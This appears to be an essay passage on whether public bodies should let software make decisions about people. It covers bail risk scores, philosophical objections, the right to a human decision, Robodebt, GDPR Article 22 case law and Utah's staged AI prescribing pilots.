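A guilty verdict can be correct or mistaken, but the right length for a sentence depends on what punishment is for, and what an offender deserves may conflict with public safety or with mercy. Solove and Matsumi point out that an algorithm can predict reoffending but cannot determine how much reoffending should matter. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS risk scores at sentencing but not treat them as the deciding factor. In *Artificial Administration in Action*, Daly sees this ruling as an attempt to fit a risk score into a process of moral judgement.

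Institutions can, however, settle many conflicts of value in advance and apply the answer to everyone. The Dane County researchers used w for the harm of one case of needless bail, relative to one signature bond followed by a new arrest. If a defendant has a chance p of a new arrest, and we assume that cash bail would prevent it, the expected harm of a signature bond is p and that of cash bail is w(1 − p). Cash bail then does less harm only when

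p > w / (1 + w)

If needless bail and an arrest after release are equally harmful, the cut-off for setting bail is a 50 per cent chance of arrest. If needless bail is three times as bad, the cut-off rises to 75 per cent. A county that publishes its choice of w, the relative weight of the two harms, makes a value judgement that voters can dispute. When each hearing officer weighs the harms privately, defendants with the same risk may get different decisions for reasons nobody can see.

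With a single w, the county still treats needless jail as equally bad for everyone, even though some people, like D. M., are their household's only earner. The county could set a higher w for sole earners, then for carers, then for people about to become parents, but it could never list every circumstance that matters, so someone has to judge the cases nobody foresaw.

Noto La Diega (2018) argues in *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making* that nobody can tell beforehand which cases will be hard. In 2016 the British Parliament passed a law against psychoactive substances. It had rejected amendments to allow poppers, a recreational drug, and some police forces enforced the law against them. The government's drug advisers then explained that poppers affect the nervous system only indirectly and so fall outside the law's definition. Software following Parliament's apparent intention would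 have got every poppers case wrong. But once the advisers had settled the question, the same answer applied to all of them. The example shows that people must be able to interpret and correct rules, which they can do without deciding each case.

Huq, who is otherwise sceptical of a right to a human decision, also thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. He was writing in 2020 about software that learns to predict outcomes. Language models can now produce moral arguments as readily as forecasts, so the difficulty has become checking whether those arguments are right. A court can compare a forecast with what happened, but it has no such record for testing a model's judgement about mercy.

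### Judging people on their own case

Many people object to being judged by a score based on what others did. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes the opposite ideal, individual justice, as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal, and he distinguishes it from consistency and non-discrimination, with which it can conflict.

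Human judges generalise too. An officer who treats a missed court date as a warning sign is relying on what other defendants did, just as Bradford Hill's doctors relied on earlier patients. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) contrasts an algorithm's reliance on patterns in a population with the law's careful evaluation of the individual, but Harris County's hurried hearings involved little such evaluation.

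The objection is stronger when a court decides what someone did. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, but a friend looking at it would notice if it were not. Statistics about a group resemble the owner's bet, because they stay the same whatever the individual did. If courts convicted people on such evidence alone, obeying the law would not protect anyone from conviction, so punishment would lose its power to deter. Huq sees no similar objection to predictions, which account for most government uses of machine learning.

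Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, objects to punishing people for predicted crimes, however accurate the prediction. She adopts the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account, in which treating people as individuals means judging them by their own past choices and recognising that they can choose differently in future. Punishing someone for a predicted crime does neither. Sabera maintains this objection even in the thought experiment of killing the young Hitler. She would allow preventive detention only in rare cases of grave danger, based on the person's own highly suspicious actions.

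Sabera's argument rules out a judge's hunch about future crimes just as it rules out a risk score. It supports punishing people only for what they have done, whoever decides, so it does not support replacing a score with an officer's forecast. Bail law often requires somebody to make a forecast, so anyone who accepts the argument should first object to the law.

Binns also warns that human judgement may be unevenly available. If software decides most cases and a person hears only some, only the applicants whose cases are heard by a person receive individual justice. Those who can afford a lawyer are more likely to be among them.

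### What numbers leave out

Solove and Matsumi respond to the Awful Human Argument that machines make a different decision from people, rather than the same decision with fewer mistakes, because machines give more weight to what can be counted. For example, a law school might use software to find applicants who are likely to pass the bar exam and get a lucrative job. The software could miss someone who would pass after a struggle, or who wants to do badly paid work in the public interest. Solove and Matsumi compare this loss to reducing a Shakespeare play to its plot.

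Language models weaken part of this objection. A model can read an applicant's essay and references, or the whole transcript of a bail hearing, without first turning them into numbers. But somebody must still have written down what matters. If the law school asks the model to find future high earners, reading the essays will only help it find them. The loss then comes from the school's choice of aim, which the admissions staff could pursue just as narrowly.

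People do not always use the detail they have, either. D. M.'s hearing officer heard about his family and still went by the convictions. Solove and Matsumi would reply that a person can at least be moved by such facts. Following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, they argue that emotions help people see what is important. Judges in the war crimes experiment favoured the sympathetic defendant, which suggests that they do respond to such facts. Whether they should have done so is part of the same disagreement about values.

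### Whether to predict individuals at all

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to software that makes decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures. They would treat every such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of common flaws. According to *AI cannot predict the future*, they read 387 news articles, reports and descriptions of programming competitions, found 47 real uses, chose the eight most consequential and checked them against seven criticisms.

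"Against Predictive Optimization" argues that flaws in systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. One flaw is that the outcome a developer can measure may differ from the one that matters, as when software predicted patients' costs to judge how much care they needed. Another is that giving people a real chance to contest decisions takes staff time, which reduces the promised savings.

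Wang and colleagues also argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court that knows who will probably miss a hearing still does not know whether jail, a text message or a lift to the courthouse would work best. Even perfect predictions might therefore have achieved little in Dane County, where cash bail seems to have rarely changed how people behaved.

Most of these flaws also affect human forecasts. A judge, for example, does not know who would respond to a text message either. Wang and colleagues have a strong case for abandoning forecasts where an institution can do without them, as Harris County did when it began releasing most people arrested for misdemeanours without assessing them. But if the law requires a forecast, the software's flaws do not make the judge's forecast any better. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer, but a developer could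 meet it partly by showing that the alternative is worse.

### Acting for moral reasons

Some philosophers would object even to software that always made the right decision. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons, which would choose their own targets. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a computer cannot exercise it. They cite Dreyfus, and their argument has the same weakness as his, because software that learns from examples does not need such a list.

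Their second objection does not depend on what software can do. If a soldier joins the army out of racial hatred but only ever kills lawful targets, his conduct is faultless, yet there seems to be something wrong with sending him to war, because he kills for the wrong reasons. A weapon, they argue, kills for no reasons at all, since it has no attitudes that would let it treat anything as a reason. The argument could extend to bail, since we would not want a magistrate who jailed exactly the right people because he enjoyed it.

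The argument relies on the disputed claim that software cannot have the relevant attitudes. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) find it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy, which moral decisions seem to need. Even if that is right, Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection, such as autonomous weapons making far fewer mistakes than soldiers. A harmless defendant might well prefer an accurate program to a well-meaning judge who jails him.

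Another reply is that the people who adopt the software are the ones acting, and they can have moral reasons. Huq points out that people supply the reasons for an automated decision earlier, when they choose its aim and its data. This reply works well for a points form, because the judges who adopt one decide how much a missed court date will count. Their choice settles every later case, much as a legislature's reasons for a speed limit cover every driver.

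This argument works less well for software that exercises more judgement. Purves and colleagues consider a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. It would be morally better in that it would spare civilians, but it would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because it would choose whom to kill. Similarly, a language model that is free to weigh everything in a file best answers the complaint about numbers, but it is also the most open to this objection. The more the model decides for itself, the less the reasons of the people who installed it explain any particular result.

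### Who answers for the result

Moral philosophers raised a related problem about blame. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon killed a civilian by mistake, it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, including the commander and the programmers. Others call this a responsibility gap.

A public body can close much of the gap by naming an official to answer for the software's decisions. That official can explain a decision, correct it and arrange compensation without having judged the case personally, if the records are good and the official has the power to change the result. It is harder to blame someone who never saw the file, but an official who adopted untested software or ignored a run of complaints deserves blame for that. Some mistakes will remain that nobody could have prevented with reasonable care. Human decisions produce those too, as when a careful judge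 releases someone who gave no sign of being dangerous and who then kills.

A person who signs a decision may have little control over it. AUSPUBLAW describes a plan in Nevada for software that reads hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommends a ruling. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the recommendation or revise it, and the agency would investigate any discrepancy. The referee would therefore have little time to weigh the evidence and might hesitate to disagree. Responsibility ought to follow control, and much of the control here belongs to whoever chose the software and set the timetable.

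An organisation can be accountable for its decisions whether people or programs make them. In D. M.'s case, a person made the decisions throughout, yet change came through a lawsuit that examined the county's whole system.

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from human dignity that a person should have the final say, or a power of review, in individual decisions about matters such as credit, healthcare, employment and criminal justice. These safeguards are quite different. Under a power of review, a bank could let software refuse every loan as long as it offered a review to anyone who asked.

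### Whether there is a right to a human decision

Proposals for a legal right to a human decision differ in scope. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of the AI and have a person decide instead, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether.

Huq considers whether accuracy, a chance to take part, reasoned decisions, individual treatment or wider social effects could justify a general right to a human decision, and concludes that none does. His hardest case is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got the mistake corrected only because one conscientious official looked into it.

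Huq argues that if everyone in Taylor's position has access to such an official, people whom the software judged correctly will appeal too, and the official will sometimes believe them. Suppose software refuses 100 applicants, ten of them wrongly. Eight of those ten appeal, along with 20 who were rightly refused, and the official is right three times out of four. The official corrects six mistakes and makes five new ones, so the total falls only from ten to nine. If just four of the wrongly refused appeal, perhaps because the others cannot get help with the forms, the official corrects three mistakes and makes five, and the total rises to 12.

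But counting both kinds of error equally may be unfair to Taylor. If wrongly refusing someone a home is twice as bad as wrongly granting one, the harm in the second version falls from 20 to 19. So the case for an appeal depends on how good the reviewer is, who appeals, and how much worse one mistake is than the other. Huq is right that people who demand a human reviewer often forget the harm done by reversing correct decisions, but that harm will not always outweigh the benefit of correcting wrong ones.

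Huq would prefer a right to what he calls a well-calibrated machine decision, one that uses sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality. Repairing the software helps everyone it is used on, whereas an appeal helps one person. He adds that an error does not in itself show that the state has wronged someone, since criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. But those courts also allow appeals, and repairing the software next year would not get Taylor housing now. An institution can hear appeals as well as repair its software, and the appeals may reveal what needs repair.

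Other legal scholars disagree about where a person is most needed. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that new laws insist on human involvement most strongly when the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and transport. Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, proposes such a right to safeguard fair trials. Huq's position is compatible with a narrow version of this right. If machines should not make morally charged judgements, an offender could reasonably claim a human judge at sentencing, but someone applying for a benefit with fixed conditions could not claim a human decision-maker on the same grounds.

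### Whether preferring a person is a reason

Whether people prefer a person or an algorithm depends a good deal on the task and on what they have seen. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people became less willing to bet on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, some of them wrong, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They named this algorithm aversion. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people who had not watched the adviser make mistakes gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, on questions such as how popular a song would become.

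A 2025 meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, covering 163 studies and about 82,000 participants, helps reconcile these results. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a person and did not think the task called for personal treatment. When either condition failed, they preferred a person. This fits the appeal of individual justice, since people most want a human decision-maker when they want their own circumstances considered. But when Jabarian and Henkel let job applicants choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI.

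A preference carries less weight if it rests on a mistake. Bonezzi and colleagues found, for example, that people overestimate how well they understand judges. Preferences may also change with experience. The Regulatory Review suggests that the public may one day demand that governments use AI to make decisions. Huq thinks software could even prevent humiliation for some people, such as welfare claimants who dread being judged by an official.

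People can also prefer a human decision because of how they wish to be treated, and no finding about accuracy would make that preference mistaken. A patient who wants to hear a diagnosis from a doctor, knowing that the software is more reliable, has a good claim to that choice because the patient bears most of the risk. The claim is weaker when other people bear the risk. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, stopped using software that was very good at identifying defective water pipes and went back to human judgement. Huq reports that human judgement found them at a far lower rate. A household with a bad pipe could therefore wait longer for a new one, even if it had not objected to the software.

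## How law and official guidance decide what may be automated

Lawmakers usually have to decide which decisions software may make alone before anyone has seen it in use. Under Australian guidance, the answer depends mainly on the type of decision and whether it calls for judgement. Under European data protection law, it depends on how much the decision affects the person. Utah has begun letting software prescribe some medicines, with supervision reduced in stages as the software meets its targets. Each approach reserves for people some decisions that software could make better, and allows software to make some that it shouldn't.

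### Discretion and the rule against rigid policies

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, explains how to recognise when a law gives an official discretion. The law might say the official "may" do something, offer several options, or set a broad standard such as being a "fit and proper person". The official then has to decide how much weight to give each fact, so the facts alone don't settle the decision. If a law pays a fixed sum to everyone over 67, however, the agency needs to know only a person's age.

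Officials with discretion may adopt a policy, but they may not apply it without regard to the individual case. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a leading English case, a ministry had a policy of giving no grants for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen wanted grants for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the ministry could follow a firm rule as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say. A program enforcing the £25 limit would have reached the same result, but it would have fettered the ministry's discretion unless applicants could also put their case to someone able to make an exception.

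The Ombudsman reports that in 2004 an official advisory council considered decision-making software generally suitable only for decisions that involved no discretion. Australian courts have not clearly settled whether a person must exercise every discretion personally, so the Ombudsman's guide tells agencies to get independent legal advice before automating discretionary decisions.

A language model can consider a new argument and depart from a policy, so using one need not fetter an official's discretion as a fixed rule does. But an agency also needs legal authority to use the model. If a law gives a power to a department's secretary, being able to weigh the facts does not authorise a model to exercise it. In Australia, legislation can provide that authority by treating the software's decision as the decision of a named official.

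### Two versions of the Australian drafting note

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal legislation, advised agencies in November 2025 that the risks of automation generally grow with the amount of "human cognition" a decision requires. The March 2026 version of OPC's advice, *Automated decision making* (2026), omits that sentence. It says that automation raises "different issues" depending on whether a decision rests on objective criteria or involves judgement.

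The newer wording is better, because the amount of thought a decision takes is a poor measure of how risky it is to automate. A person has to think hard to predict reoffending from a thick file, yet formulas usually do it at least as well. An Australian government did great harm by automating the division of a year's income by 26, which takes almost no thought.

Less has changed in practice than the new wording suggests. Both versions give the same six examples of judgement, which range from whether an action is in the public interest to whether someone has "appropriate qualifications". Both also warn that Senate committees will look for automated discretion, and refer agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for advice.

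OPC also dropped its November suggestion that agencies automating such decisions might need written procedures listing the circumstances in which an official would always decide the same way. With such procedures, a licensing agency could let software approve applicants who held a recognised qualification and had no convictions, and send everyone else to an official. Without a division like this, a test based on the type of decision can leave officials handling thousands of easy cases because a few cases of that type are hard.

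Italy has moved further from this test. *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (Iorio, 2026) explains that Italian lawyers at first thought automation acceptable only where officials had no discretion. The courts have since become more open to automation, but they insist that people can follow the reasoning and that a human official adopts the final decision.

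### Robodebt

The Australian government began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, because the benefit for each fortnight depended on it. The department took people's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the fortnights, and treated any gap between this average and the reported income as a sign of overpayment.

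Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the year and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight, truthfully reporting no income. She then stops claiming and takes a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, so she has earned $26,000 by the end of the year. The department averages this over 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned $1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, an income of $1,000 would reduce it by $450. The department therefore demands $450 for each of the 13 fortnights when she was claiming, or $5,850 in total, although she owes nothing because she had no income in those fortnights.

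Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits rarely do. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. Some of them did not pay, but The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with victims the next year.

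The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that Holmes recommended in a sealed chapter that the authorities consider action, including prosecution, against several people.

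Robodebt's calculation required no discretion, so the department could have automated it under a test based only on whether a decision needs judgement. Having staff decide each case would not have helped much either, since a clerk following the same averaging rule would have sent the same demands, though more slowly. Under the Ombudsman's guide, agencies should also not automate where this would break the law or make decisions less accurate, and Robodebt did both.

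Holmes also recommended that agencies tell the public in plain language when they automate decisions. Holding Redlich's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* (2026) describes an official review of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. In the information that freedom of information law requires them to publish, only 17 per cent disclosed that they automated decisions and 43 per cent did not mention the subject, though some may not have been using their authority. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must describe the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially shapes.

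### Significant effects under Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies whether or not a decision needs judgement. It covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree, such as the refusal of a loan. It forbids them, with three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
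- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by buying scores from another company and having an employee make the formal decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this kind of arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the agency described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

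The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that if a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

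The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the score itself counts as the decision. A lender that departed from its scores in about a quarter of cases, as the commissioner in Dane County did, could argue more convincingly that a person was deciding.

A second case was about the explanation itself. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was good, so it did not explain the refusal.

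The CJEU ruled in 2025 that people in this position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz-notizen. The company does not have to hand over the algorithm. It could, for example, tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims an answer would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court can examine the information privately and decide how much the customer should see.

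The word "actually" makes this standard demanding, because neither an explanation constructed afterwards nor a language model's own written reasons reliably meets it.

Article 22 covers cases that a test for judgement would miss, such as a fully automated decision that someone owes a welfare debt. But it applies whether or not the software decides better than people. A company whose software assessed loan applications more accurately and fairly than its staff would need one of the exceptions, just as a company with bad software would. The wording also makes no exception for decisions in the person's favour. Yet a customer's consent can permit full automation by a mediocre program, although other parts of the GDPR require accurate data. A company can also avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer with real authority, even if that reviewer, like many in the experiments on advice, does not improve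 the decisions.

### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rule on automated decisions. In most cases, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, though it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

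The British law therefore relies more on people noticing mistakes and complaining. That may work for someone who can see that a lender has recorded the wrong salary, but a job applicant who gets a low score for a recorded interview has no obvious way to tell whether the score is wrong.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, which would make clear that a company can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws to reduce costs for business (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The EU's member states agreed their position on the data protection changes on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the EU institutions come next.

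Trade unionists object to the package. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have used their GDPR right to access their data to defend their rights at work.

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must design systems for these uses so that people can understand their limits, watch for mistakes, and override or stop them. The Act does not generally require a person to decide each case, so an employer could comply by having trained staff supervise software that rejects applicants. The Commission's package also proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from August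 2026.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah's government can suspend a rule for one AI product for a limited period and monitor the results. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a one-year pilot in which its app prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, and the app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

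ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's plan for reducing supervision.

| Patients | What doctors do |
| --- | --- |
| First 100 | Two doctors must approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

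To move to the next stage, the app must agree with doctors 95 per cent of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing.

The target for agreement is fairly demanding. An app that agreed with doctors in only 90 per cent of cases in the long run would have about a 6 per cent chance of agreeing in at least 95 of the first 100. The target for harm is much weaker, because serious harm is rare. An app that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61 per cent chance of treating 500 patients without seriously harming any (0.999⁵⁰⁰). This weakness matters less for acne creams than it would for heart drugs.

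The monthly samples could also miss mistakes. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a random 10 per cent sample would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The app could agree with doctors and still be wrong. If it chose better treatments than doctors in a tenth of cases, it would probably fail a test of agreement, while an app that copied a common medical mistake could pass. The doctors also approve or review a prescription that the app has already written, which may make them more likely to agree. They could instead prescribe for the same patients without seeing the app's choice, and the company could check after a few months which choices had worked.

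The law still holds the company responsible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to exclude liability for medical harm caused by the app's output, and from suggesting that the state endorses the product.

An earlier Utah pilot lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state defended its safeguards. Incidents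 reported so far have posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients.

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, compares this kind of permission to a medical licence and wants standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The comparison helps in judging how much testing is enough. A doctor's licence reasonably takes years of training and exams because it covers a vast range of conditions, whereas Nolla's permission covers one condition and a few treatments, and the state can check most of what the app does.

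Staged testing works less well for bail because of selective labels: a court can see whether defendants reoffend or miss hearings on bail only if it releases them. It may therefore be tempted to measure how often the software agrees with its own officials instead of measuring outcomes. Software that agreed with Harris County's hearing officers 95 per cent of the time would have reproduced the practices that led to the lawsuit.

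### What each approach would have made of Robodebt

A requirement to test before launch would have suited Robodebt much better. The department could have taken a few hundred past recipients who still had their payslips, calculated their debts by averaging, and compared the results with their actual fortnightly earnings. This would have immediately revealed cases like that of the woman in the example.

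A rule like Article 22 would have required a law authorising automated debt decisions and safeguards for the people affected. That might have stopped the scheme, because the inquiry found that the scheme was known from the start to conflict with social security law (Schneider, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). But Parliament could have changed the law, and averaging would have been just as inaccurate afterwards.

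Either safeguard would also have needed someone outside the department with the power to halt the scheme, since officials who ignored legal advice could have ignored a failed trial too. Utah gives a regulator that power by requiring written state approval between stages. In Australia, it took a court ruling to halt the scheme, more than four years after it began.
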